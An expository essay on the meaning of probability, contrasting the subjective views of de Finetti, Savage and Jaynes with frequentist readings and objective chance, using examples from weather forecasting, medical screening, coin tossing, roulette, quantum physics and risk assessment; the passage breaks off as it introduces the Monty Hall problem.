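# Subjective probability as an aid to judgment, and why subjective does not mean arbitrary

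## What a probability judgment says

Probability is the mathematics of uncertain events. A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began the subject in the 1650s, in letters about games of chance, and Andrey Kolmogorov published its standard axioms in 1933. Most mathematicians accept those rules, but people still disagree about what the numbers mean. On the subjective reading, a probability measures how plausible a person, the assessor, finds an event, given what that person knows. On the frequentist reading, it is the relative frequency of an outcome in a class or long series of cases.

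Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Whether that statement is right depends partly on what counts as rain. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that for the US National Weather Service, the event is at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a particular point during a stated period, typically twelve hours. This explanation doesn't define the 30%, however, because it uses the word "chance" again.

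People interpret a 30% chance of rain in different ways. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York whether it means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, which is what meteorologists usually intend. In the four European cities, the most common choice was time. One woman in Berlin had a different interpretation, that 30 out of every 100 clouds would be black.

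Even someone who knows exactly what the forecaster means by a 30% chance of rain cannot check the number the next day, because neither rain nor dry weather would show it to be wrong. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter points out that anyone can measure tomorrow's temperature and compare it with the forecast, but no instrument can measure tomorrow's probability of rain.

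### Two readings of the same forecast

A frequentist makes the forecast checkable by treating tomorrow as one of a class of similar days. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg explains in WAMC's *Pop quiz 20 percent chance of rain do you need an umbrella* (2014) that if rain followed on 200 of 1,000 recorded days with similar weather conditions, there is a 20% chance of rain. The number is then a fact about the records, and two people who count the same days must get the same answer.

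On the frequentist reading, the number no longer describes tomorrow in particular, because tomorrow happens only once and its own frequency of rain will be either 0 or 1. Richard von Mises, who worked out the frequentist view in terms of infinite series of trials, accepted this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes him as saying that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". The same would apply to the probability that a named candidate wins a particular election. The frequency can also change depending on which days count as similar.

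On the subjective reading, the forecast is about tomorrow. The probability is a measure of how strongly the forecaster expects rain, given the pressure charts, the model runs and the forecaster's experience with both. Records of similar days are evidence for that judgment, and often very good evidence. Some meteorologists describe their forecasts this way. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote two from Hamburg who wrote that a published rain probability is usually a subjective estimate by the meteorologist on duty.

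Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician whose slogan was that probability does not exist, saw two opposed tendencies behind the many schools of probability. One is to admit only statistical data, or something similarly objective, and to keep belief out of probability altogether. Followers of the other think this cannot be done. De Finetti thought the criticisms on all sides were well founded, and compatible once people took some care over interpretation.

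### The rules of calculation

The dispute leaves the arithmetic alone. Frequentists and subjectivists use the same definition of a probability function, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, point out, and differ over its interpretation. In elementary form there are three rules:

- No probability is below 0.
- The probability that one or other of all the possibilities occurs is 1.
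- If A and B cannot both occur, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Rain and no rain exclude each other and exhaust the possibilities, so an assessor who gives rain 30% must give no rain 70%. To find the probability that at least one of two overlapping events occurs, the assessor adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability of the overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice. With a fair die, the probability of "odd or less than 4" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6, or 4/6, because 1 and 3 are both odd and less than 4.

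Conditional probability is the probability of one event given another:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

The vertical bar means "given". The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, which is 1/3. In effect, the assessor ignores every case in which B is false and finds the share of the remaining cases in which A is true.

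Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, takes one more step. The probability of "A and B" equals P(A | B) × P(B), and it also equals P(B | A) × P(A). Set the two products equal, divide by P(B), and the result is:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Bayes' rule relates the probability of some evidence if a hypothesis is true to the probability of the hypothesis given that evidence. People often know the first and want to know the second.

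The rules of probability assign 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, but they do not determine which other numbers to start with. An assessor can obey them by giving rain 30% and no rain 70%, or by giving rain 90% and no rain 10%.

### A positive test

Suppose a medical screening test is given to a group in which 1% of people have a condition. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people. If someone in the group tests positive, how probable is it that they have the condition?

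Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, put this problem, with breast cancer as the condition, to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them believed that the answer was between 80% and 90%, and another 19% believed that it was 1%. The correct answer is about 9%. It is easiest to see with 1,000 people in place of percentages:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
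|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Do not have it | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 have the condition, or 9.2%. Healthy people are so numerous that even a modest false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result without rounding to whole people. The probability of having the condition and testing positive is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891. The total probability of testing positive is therefore 0.0981, and the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 0.092.

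Doctors who gave the popular answer of 80% to 90% seem to have confused the detection rate, which is the probability of a positive result given the condition, with the probability of the condition given a positive result. The answer of 1% treats the test as uninformative. By the end of the session, 87% of the doctors could do the calculation. The error was real and had consequences for patients, and calling the answer a matter of opinion would not have excused it.

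The 1% is called the prior probability, which the assessor holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the 9% is the posterior, held afterwards. Both terms are relative to that piece of evidence. A prior can rest on earlier experience, and the 1% here presumably comes from somebody having counted cases. The posterior then serves as the prior for any further evidence. A positive result is ten times as probable in a person with the condition as in a healthy one (90% against 9%), so it multiplies the odds of having the condition by ten, from 1 to 99 up to 10 to 99. If the same person tests positive again, and the errors of the two tests are unrelated, the odds become 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50%.

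The probability after a test depends heavily on the prior. If a person comes from a group in which 10% have the condition, one positive result on the same test raises the probability that they have it to about 53%. Two doctors who see the same result and calculate correctly will disagree if they started from different priors.

So a probability is always "given" some information, even when nobody mentions it. The physicist D'Agostini (2000) argues in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* that all probability is conditional, because uncertainty depends on what a person knows. A common notation is P(A | K), where K is the assessor's background knowledge, meaning the data, models, assumptions and experience behind the judgment. In the screening example, K contains the three rates and the fact that the person comes from the group, but no family history. A doctor who knows that several of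 the person's relatives had the condition has a different K, and so has good reason to give a different probability.

The frequentist and subjectivist readings differ only in what the 9% describes. A frequentist takes it to be the share of people testing positive who have the condition. A subjectivist can also take it to be the judgment that someone who knows the rates and little else makes about this one patient, who either has the condition or does not.

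### The worry about arbitrariness, and three meanings of "subjective"

If a probability expresses a person's belief, any number may seem as good as another. Two neighbours look at the same sky, and one gives rain a probability of 30% while the other gives it 80%. If they are only describing their own states of mind, and both are sincere, then neither is mistaken, and nobody planning a picnic has a reason to consult either of them. The statistician R. A. Fisher complained that his Bayesian opponents seemed forced to treat probability as a measure of "merely psychological tendencies", of no use to science. Berkovitz quotes him in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, along with Dawid and Galavotti, who more recently reported that researchers in several fields suspect subjectivists of an "anything goes" approach.

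Much of the force of this worry comes from the word "subjective", which people use in at least three ways.

A probability, like an opinion, has to be held by someone. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026) attributes this view to de Finetti, who called probability a way of expressing "our degree of confidence" and denied that it was a property of things. A person's probability can still be criticized, just as a surveyor's estimate of a bridge's length can be careless. But the surveyor's estimate can be checked against the bridge's actual length, while on de Finetti's view there is no true probability of rain tomorrow.

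**A probability judgment depends on the information of the person making it.** In Scientific American, Spiegelhalter describes flipping a coin, looking at it, covering it up and asking his audience for their probability of heads. Most people hesitate, then answer "50–50". The coin has already landed, so their number can only express what they do not know. Spiegelhalter has seen the coin and would have to give 0 or 1, yet neither he nor his audience is at fault. Jaynes, an American physicist and a leading Bayesian, was referring to this dependence when he called probability a property of "our state of knowledge". Costa reports his view that two rational people with the same information should ideally arrive at the same number.

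When a probability judgment is **unconstrained**, the assessor may state any number, and no evidence or argument counts against it. This is what "arbitrary" means as a charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the corresponding theory "unconstrained subjectivism", on which "anyone goes, and hence anything goes". Spiegelhalter rejects it with the example of a man who is 99.9% certain that he can fly off his roof.

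A probability is arbitrary only if it is unconstrained, and it can be subjective in both of the other ways without being arbitrary. In an example from D'Agostini, six identical-looking boxes each contain five balls. One box has no white balls, the next has one, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random and draws a ball, which has a 50% probability of being white. The ball is white, and it goes back into the box. The probability that the next draw from the same box is white is now 73%, because the first draw has made the boxes with many white balls more plausible. The possible shares of white balls in the box are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, and a long run of draws would settle near one of those figures, so the 73% is not a physical property of the box. It depends entirely on what the assessor knows, but anyone who has the same information and calculates correctly will get 73%.

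The boxes are an easy case because the random choice gives each box a starting probability of 1/6 and the assessor knows the full list of possible contents. For rain tomorrow, or the success of a new drug, somebody has to supply both the possibilities and the starting numbers, and competent people may supply different ones, so the worry is still partly justified there. But probability is not alone in relying on assumptions. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), replied to Spiegelhalter that the same could be said of just about any area of mathematics that people apply to the world.

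Some specialists would replace the word "subjective". On a mailing list in 2021, Vladik Kreinovich passed on a colleague's observation that in many applied fields the word suggests an unjustified gut feeling, and that "judgmental" or "expert-based" would be better. Doria, in *important terminological observation*, defended "subjective" because it draws attention to how much a person's knowledge depends on the information they have. Both were referring to justified judgments, and a judgment can be better or worse justified.

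An assessor's freedom in choosing a probability depends on the work that goes into it. The assessor states the event and the knowledge behind the judgment, makes the number consistent with his or her other probabilities, and lists the possibilities and gives them starting values. The assessor then revises those values using observed frequencies, which requires choosing a class of cases to count. Other people with the same evidence may still give different numbers, and eventually the forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Each step rules out some numbers but still leaves choices. The decision to treat probability as belonging to the assessor comes before all these steps, and de Finetti, Jaynes and the American statistician Leonard Savage each had their own reasons for making it.

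## Why de Finetti, Savage and Jaynes placed probability in the assessor

De Finetti, Savage and Jaynes all took a forecaster's 30% chance of rain to describe the forecaster's own position, not a property of the weather, but they defined probability differently. For de Finetti it was how strongly a person expects an event, for Savage it was what the person's choices reveal about that expectation, and for Jaynes it was how plausible a given body of information makes a proposition.

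### De Finetti on defining a probability and finding one

De Finetti's slogan, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", appears in the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reprints the preface with comments on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. In it, de Finetti groups objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. He accepted that people are uncertain and that calculating with probabilities helps them, but he denied that there is a true probability that could make theirs right or wrong.

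De Finetti made the argument behind the slogan much earlier, in *Probabilism* (1989), an essay first published in Italian in 1931. He calls a statement objective if people always know when to call it true and when to call it false. By this test, "Rain will fall tomorrow" is objective, but "the probability of rain tomorrow is 30%" is not. He thought that when people call an event probable, they mean that they would be surprised to learn it had not happened. In *La prévision* (1937), he used betting to express that feeling as a number. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. If a person would as readily buy the ticket as sell it for 30 cents, that person's probability of rain is 30%.

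De Finetti accepted that a die's six equal faces, or the fact that sixes come up in about a sixth of throws, are good reasons for giving a six a probability of 1/6. But he didn't think either explained what the number means, so he could accept both reasons and still place probability in the assessor.

The definition from symmetry treats probability as the proportion of equally probable cases that are favourable. This is circular, because understanding "equally probable" already requires the concept of probability. Somebody also has to judge that the differences between the cases do not matter, such as the different numbers and positions of the balls in a lottery. In a passage that Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reproduces, de Finetti reversed the principle, saying that a symmetry matters, in someone's opinion, if it leads that person to give the symmetrical events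 the same probability.

Defining probability as long-run frequency is circular in a similar way. A fair coin may well land heads 490 or 512 times in 1,000 tosses. The law of large numbers guarantees only that the frequency will *probably* be close to the probability, so a definition that relies on this law uses the word it should explain. De Finetti argued that changing "probably" to "with practical certainty" does not help, because practical certainty is just a very high probability.

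De Finetti distinguished what a probability means from how one finds it, so he could still use symmetry and frequency as evidence. In his preface, he calls the rival definitions based on them "useless per se", but "useful and good as valid auxiliary devices" within the subjective theory. Similarly, counting a tree's rings is an excellent way to find its age, although "age" does not mean "number of rings". An actuary who agrees with de Finetti still consults the mortality tables. De Finetti also identified a condition, exchangeability, under which people must learn from frequencies to be consistent with their own opinions.

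The mathematician Henri Poincaré had objected that insurance companies rely on probability calculations and pay dividends whose "objective reality is incontestable". De Finetti replied that actuaries who call a profit practically certain are expressing their confidence, and that someone who confidently expected a dividend has nothing to explain when it is paid. His reply leaves out why the actuaries' confidence was a better guide than the confidence of investors who may have felt just as sure about a scheme that went bankrupt. A theory without true probabilities still needs a way to compare beliefs with results.

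De Finetti was just as uncompromising about unreasonable people. Suppose a numerologist gives lottery number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up and number 39 a probability of 8/10. Consistency then requires him to give a probability of at least 7/10 to both coming up, because the probability that at least one doesn't is at most 1/10 + 2/10. De Finetti agreed that the numerologist was crazy, but thought that calling him mistaken made no more sense than calling someone mistaken for enjoying the taste of castor oil.

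De Finetti denied that placing probability in the assessor makes it arbitrary. He asked readers to distinguish the arbitrary from the subjective and caprice from instinct. People do not choose their opinions at will, and hardly anyone could decide to expect rain from a clear sky. This answers the objection that subjective probabilities are whims, but it still lets us criticize a sincere numerologist only for being inconsistent.

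### Savage on choices, Jaynes on information

Savage inferred a person's probabilities from the choices they would make. Someone could be offered a prize if it rains tomorrow, or the same prize if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. They might prefer to bet on rain when the bag holds 20 red balls, prefer the bag when it holds 40, and have no preference when it holds 30. The prize is the same either way, so the preference has to come from the probabilities, and the person's probability of rain is 30%.

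In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if guided by exact probabilities. The theorem is about an idealized person, and real people often break the conditions. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that he preferred the word "personalistic" to "subjective". In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, he called the statisticians who shared his views "personalists".

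Jaynes started from reasoning. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he imagines a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest. This does not follow logically from what he sees, since the man could be the owner, on his way home from a masquerade party, rescuing his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. The policeman is also drawing on experience. If police officers saw this several times a night and the masked man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon ignore such scenes.

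Jaynes regarded probability theory as the logic of this kind of inference, and he used a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox to show that consistent plausibilities must follow the rules of probability. For Jaynes, the probability that the man is a thief is the degree to which the policeman's information supports that conclusion. It therefore depends more on the information, which other people could share, than on the policeman's temperament.

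Jaynes (1989), in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, gave the name "mind projection fallacy" to the error of treating such a number as a physical property. He compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a strip of film look like real objects moving across a screen. *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990) describes two forms of the error. People may mistake something they have imagined for something real, or their own ignorance for indecision in nature. Someone who thinks a face-down card has no definite suit until it is turned over makes the second mistake.

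Jaynes thought the fallacy had held back physics, and his example was sugar spreading through water. Sugar drifts from where it is concentrated to where it is not, even though water molecules knock each sugar molecule left and right equally often, which seems to make its average movement zero. In a simplified version of his solution, 300 sugar molecules are one step to the left of some point and 100 are one step to the right, and each jumps left or right with probability 1/2. About 150 arrive from the left and 50 from the right, so the probability that a molecule now at that point last jumped to the right is 3/4. No force pushes it that way, but knowing where the sugar used to be changes the estimate of how the molecule has been moving. With the full calculation, Jaynes recovered Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion.

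Jaynes added that people who think of probabilities as physically real feel it is wrong to change one merely because they have learned something. But a frequentist can also reach 3/4 by counting the 200 arrivals, so the example supports using prior information more than it supports Jaynes's view of what a probability is.

### Coins, roulette and single events

De Finetti, Savage and Jaynes could all appeal to the covered coin, where someone who has looked and someone who has not are both right to give different numbers. De Finetti quotes an earlier writer's remark that people can bet on a coin while it is in the air, when its motion already determines the result. They can bet because they cannot predict it. For the same reason, he held that someone who has not computed the 2,001st digit of π can give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist whose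 work Jaynes followed, disagreed about mathematical cases like this because he thought the rules of mathematics already made each answer certain or impossible. On Bayesian Spectacles, Wagenmakers asks why the laws of physics would not then do the same for a coin.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips and found that the coin landed with its starting side up about 51% of the time. An observer who saw the coin start heads up should therefore give heads 51%, one who did not notice how it started should give 50%, and one who has seen the result should give 0 or 100%. If 50% were a property of this particular toss, the first and third observers would be wrong.

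A frequentist can reply that each observer is giving the frequency for a different class: all tosses, tosses that start heads up, or tosses already known to have landed one way. This is a good reply, because the example proves only that a probability depends on how someone describes the case, not that it is a belief. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) extends this dependence to all probabilities, arguing that each comes from some method of prediction that uses certain facts and ignores the rest.

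Jaynes treated the toss itself as a problem in mechanics. In a draft chapter, *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), he reports tossing the metal lid of a small pickle jar about six feet into the air and letting it land on a linoleum floor. The lid's centre of gravity is off-centre, so it behaves like a biased coin. He called the inside "heads" and, after ten practice tosses of each kind, got these results:

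| Way of tossing | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heads stays uppermost in the air | 100 | 99 |
| Tails stays uppermost in the air | 50 | 0 |
| Spins on its edge before falling | 100 | 0 |
| Turns over and over | 100 | 54 |

The lid had the same bias in all 350 tosses, so the frequency of heads cannot be a property of the lid alone. An opponent may call most of these throws cheating and insist that the lid has a definite probability of heads when tossed fairly. Jaynes asked for a definition of "fairly". If it means "so that heads comes up with the right frequency", the definition is circular. If it means a particular mixture of throws, the question becomes how often each kind of throw occurs, and physics applies to the thrower as well. Someone who assigns the probability to the whole arrangement, including the thrower, can accept the results in the table but still has to answer that question.

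Edward Thorp, a mathematician, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the same idea to use in casinos. Thorp (1998), in *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer*, recalls that roulette players could often bet until a revolution or two before the ball dropped, when the ball's speed gave some indication of where it would land. He and Shannon bought a regulation wheel and by June 1961 had built a computer the size of a cigarette pack. The wearer timed the wheel and the ball with switches under the big toes, and the computer played a musical tone through an earpiece to indicate which eighth of the wheel to bet on.

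The ball bounced unpredictably, and the typical error was about 10 pockets on a wheel of 38, but the predictions still gave the player an advantage. A winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so a player who knows nothing about the ball's speed gives each number a probability of 1/38 and expects to lose about 5%. Thorp reports an expected gain of about 44% on the best single number, which corresponds to a probability of 1/25, because 36 × 1/25 = 1.44. In Las Vegas that summer, the computer did as well as in the laboratory, but the thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking, so the pair staked ten-cent chips and never bet seriously. Höltgen describes the device as successfully deployed, which somewhat overstates its use.

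For the same spin, 1/38 was a sensible probability for an ordinary player and 1/25 was a sensible one for Thorp. Thorp's was more useful because he had better information, so placing probability in the assessor does not make all assessors' probabilities equally good.

Many events that people want to predict have no long series of trials behind them. De Finetti asked whether rain tomorrow was more probable than Rome winning the next football championship. People can usually answer such questions roughly, and they bet on them. *On rereading Savage* concludes that their probabilities must be something other than long-run frequencies. Refusing to give a number, as von Mises did for the death of one person, does not help someone who has to decide, and counting similar cases requires judging which cases are similar.

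An opinion about a single event need not be exact. In an example that de Finetti took from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, someone gives a probability of 9/10 that the doctor will come and 1/3 that he will cure the patient if he comes, so the probability of both is 3/10. If the person can say only that the first probability is between 0.80 and 0.95 and the second between 0.25 and 0.40, the probability of both is between 0.20 and 0.38. De Finetti regarded exact probabilities as a useful fiction, like exact lengths in physics.

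### Whether the same information fixes the same number

Jaynes's view that the same information should lead to the same number is most persuasive where the information includes a symmetry. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"*, he imagined telling the probabilist William Feller that he had been dealt the seven of clubs in every one of 1,000 fair deals at bridge. Feller, he wrote, would have thought of (1/4)^1000, or about 10^−602, and concluded that Jaynes was lying. Feller could have judged this without a record of trillions of deals, because he knew that where a card ends up depends on the forces acting on it and not on the number printed on its face. Jaynes held that anyone with this knowledge must assign equal probabilities to all the cards, and he developed a method called maximum entropy for cases with less obvious symmetries.

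De Finetti would also have expected a lie, but he did not think the information compelled anyone to expect one. He argued that when people say the printed number has no influence, they mean only that learning it would not change their probabilities. In his example, someone who denies that eclipses cause wars is saying that an eclipse would not make them expect a war. On this view, Jaynes's argument from symmetry assumes the judgment it is supposed to justify. Savage sided with de Finetti and accepted that reasonable people can hold different probabilities on the same evidence.

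Physicists still argue about this. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, quote the physicist Markus Mueller, who thinks the difference is artificial. He suggests that there should be one correct probability given everything an agent knows, sees and remembers. Fuchs and Stacey reply that no agent ever has such a complete list, and that any probability involves a "leap of faith". Their reply works against a rule that takes in a whole life's experience, but it has less force in a problem with a short list of stated facts, such as the six boxes of balls, where Jaynes's rule gives a definite answer. How much his rule constrains anyone depends on how often practical problems resemble the boxes.

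### The case for chance

Radioactive decay is harder to reconcile with the view of de Finetti, Savage and Jaynes than coins and roulette are. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so a tritium atom has a probability of roughly 5.5% of decaying within a year. Thorp could improve on 1/38 by timing the roulette ball, but on the standard understanding of quantum theory, nobody can improve on 5.5%, because there is nothing further about the atom to find out. That probability also explains how quickly a sample of tritium decays, and samples decayed at that rate before anyone assigned probabilities to them.

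Many philosophers therefore believe in chance, a probability that belongs to the world regardless of what anyone knows. One version, associated with Karl Popper, treats chance as a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) explains that frequencies can confirm a propensity but are not identical to it. So a single atom can have a propensity even if it is the only atom of its kind.

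The philosopher David Lewis was a subjectivist who accepted chance. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), saw no need to insist that "where subjective credence leaves off, there nonsense begins", and held that science requires both ideas. He connected them with a rule that he called the Principal Principle:

P(A | chance of A is x) = x.

Someone who knows that the chance of an event is x should give it a probability of x. Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their confidence in each. If they are 80% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and 20% confident that it is 0.9, their probability of heads should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

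The rule has an exception. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a person whose reliable crystal ball shows the coin landing heads. That person should expect heads even if the chance is 0.5, so Lewis limited the rule to people without such "inadmissible" evidence, roughly evidence that bears on the outcome other than by bearing on its chance. Whether evidence is admissible depends on when the person is asking and, in relativity theory, also on where. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) therefore ties each chance to a point in space and time.

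If Lewis is right, a subjective probability has to be more than consistent. A physicist who is sure that the chance of decay is 5.5%, but would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the atom decays, is ignoring something he knows. The assessor's judgment is still necessary, though. In the coin example, the 80% and the 20% are themselves subjective probabilities.

### The replies

De Finetti would have rejected the condition in Lewis's formula, because he held that "the probability is p" states no fact, so nobody can learn it or treat it as a hypothesis. People can learn how many atoms have decayed so far, and he thought facts of this kind were all they needed.

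Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who developed a subjective theory independently of de Finetti, kept the word "chance" but redefined it. In a 1928 note he pointed out that chances cannot be anyone's actual degrees of belief. A run of 1,000 heads has the same chance as a run of 999 heads followed by a tail, yet everyone would expect the former more, presumably because so many heads would make them suspect the coin. Ramsey proposed that chances are degrees of belief in a simplified system, which real people's beliefs partly resemble. People choose the system because it is simple and gives a high chance to the facts they have observed. Chances therefore depend on evidence, and most physicists will agree on them, even though they are not an additional feature of the world. But if the chance belongs to our system and not to the atom, it is not obvious how it can explain why tritium decays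 as it does.

Jaynes thought that quantum physicists had projected their ignorance onto nature. When light falls on a metal surface, it ejects electrons at moments that no known property of the light determines. He wrote in *Physics of "Random Experiments"* that a biologist in that position would look for another cause, whereas physicists had declared that there was none. An experiment can show only that nobody has found a cause, not that none exists.

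Experiments have ruled out more than Jaynes acknowledged. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on how closely distant measurements can agree if local causes determine their results and the experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of those causes. Many experiments have since exceeded the limit. Deterministic theories are still possible, but they must give up one of Bell's assumptions, for instance by letting distant events influence each other instantly. The search for hidden causes remains open, but physicists are no longer simply neglecting it.

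Jaynes also had an argument that does not depend on hidden causes. Suppose a source emits particles at a constant average rate, and a counter records ten in an hour. A calculation in *Probability Theory as Logic* implies that the expected number in the first half hour is then five, whatever the rate. The total for the hour cannot have caused the count in the first half hour, so the conditional probabilities behind this expectation do not measure a physical tendency. Defenders of propensities can accept this and reserve the word for probabilities of effects given their causes, but then propensities cover only some of the probabilities that scientists use.

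The quantum Bayesians, or QBists, accept that nature is undetermined and still place probability in the assessor. Fuchs and Stacey take QBism's view of probability from de Finetti. They treat a quantum state as a catalogue of one agent's beliefs about what will happen if that agent acts on a system, so two agents can give the same system different states. They read the Born rule, the formula physicists use to get probabilities from quantum states, as advice about how an agent's probabilities should fit together.

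Their example is the spin of a particle, which a physicist can measure along any direction, always with the result "up" or "down". Ordinary probability theory allows someone to be certain of "up" along both the x axis and the z axis, but quantum theory does not. Quantum theory also requires an agent who gives "up" 80% along x and 50% along z to give it about 71% along the direction halfway between them. Agents who find the 71% absurd may change the other numbers instead, but they have to make the whole set agree. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) describes such requirements as extra coherence relations, which a gambler should respect because of what the world is like. The demands on an assessor can therefore come partly from physics, even if physics doesn't dictate any single probability.

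QBism treats probabilities as betting dispositions, which critics find too subjective. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) calls this a particularly radical subjectivism, and *QBism and relational interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2025) argues that quantum probabilities are neither in the external world nor subjective. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* agrees with the QBists that the Born rule is a norm for belief, but holds that the rule conveys objective probabilities.

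QBists and people who believe in objective chance disagree about what is wrong with a physicist who gives a tritium atom a 50% probability of decaying within a year. Someone who believes in objective chance can say that the number is false, but a QBist has to find the fault in the physicist's other beliefs or in how he has responded to the record of past decays.

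## Stating the event and the knowledge behind the number

To criticize a probability, one must know which event it is about and what the assessor knew. De Finetti answered the question of what a probability is by asking three more: the probability of what, in what circumstances, and evaluated by whom (quoted in Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues, 2018, *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science*).

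Suppose an engineer at a water-treatment plant has to state the probability that a new pump will fail within a year. "Fail" could mean that the pump stops, leaks or delivers less water than it should, and the year could begin at delivery or at the first start. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) recommends testing such wording by asking whether a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could answer without first asking what the question means. The clairvoyant could not give "the price of wheat in 1980" without knowing the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date and the exchange.

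The engineer therefore defines the event as the pump stopping for more than an hour, within 365 days of its first start, because one of its own parts has broken. Anyone with the maintenance log can later tell whether that happened. The manual also warns against events that the assessor's own decisions can change. If more frequent servicing would prevent a breakdown, the engineer has to set the servicing schedule before giving a number.

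Next comes the background knowledge, K. The engineer has three counts:

| Pumps counted | Failed within a year | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| This model, at other sites | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| All makes, at this site | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| All pumps on record | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

K also includes assumptions, for instance that the people who kept these records meant the same thing by "failed" and that the new pump will do similar work. The counts alone do not determine the probability, because the engineer still has to judge which pumps are most like the new one. Suppose for now that the engineer says 15%. Because K is written down, a colleague who disagrees can point to a miscounted record, a false assumption or something the engineer forgot.

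### Aven's scheme and the urn

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, once presented a risk assessment to a company's top management, and one manager asked what the probability figures meant. Aven had no good answer. *The Role of the Subjectivist Position in the Probabilization of Forensic Science* (Biedermann, 2015) quotes his account, in which he says he "could not live with" this.

*A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) describes a risk by five things, (A, C, U, P, K). For the pump, A is the failure and C is its consequences, such as days without treated water. U is the uncertainty about whether A will occur and what C will be, P is the set of probabilities that express this uncertainty, and K is the knowledge behind them. An older and widely used scheme lists only scenarios, their probabilities and their consequences. Aven objects that probabilities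 are an imperfect tool for describing uncertainty, so a report that gives only the probabilities can hide much of the risk.

For Aven, a probability of 0.1 means that the assessor is as uncertain about the event as about drawing one particular ball at random from an urn of ten. Savage's bag of 100 balls works the same way. If the engineer finds a pump failure as probable as drawing a red ball when 15 are red, the probability is 15%. Betting prices can also measure this probability, but the urn requires no money. As Biedermann points out, it also requires no series of trials, because the engineer compares one draw with one event. The comparison is harder to use for very rare events, because few people can feel the difference between one ball in a million and one in ten million. Taroni and colleagues admit that bets and lotteries are difficult to apply to rare DNA profiles.

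Aven's main example is a liquefied natural gas plant on the west coast of Norway, with neighbours less than a kilometre away. In his simplified model, the analysts give a gas release a probability of 0.005. If the gas ignites immediately (probability 0.3), nobody outside the plant is exposed. If it does not, it may ignite later (0.2), and then it either causes a fire that kills five people (0.4) or explodes and kills ten (0.6). The probability of five deaths is 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.00028, and the probability of ten deaths is 0.00042.

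These exact-looking figures depend on assumptions in K about how many neighbours are exposed and what share of them would die. The real plant was assessed once before the engineering studies and again later using the detailed design. The estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high in the second assessment. Both teams could have calculated correctly, because the second knew much more about the plant.

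### How the evidence arrived

Assessors should use all their relevant evidence, which philosophers call the requirement of total evidence. People easily forget that this includes how the evidence reached them. The standard illustration is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3, which is empty. The problem is whether the contestant should switch to door 2.

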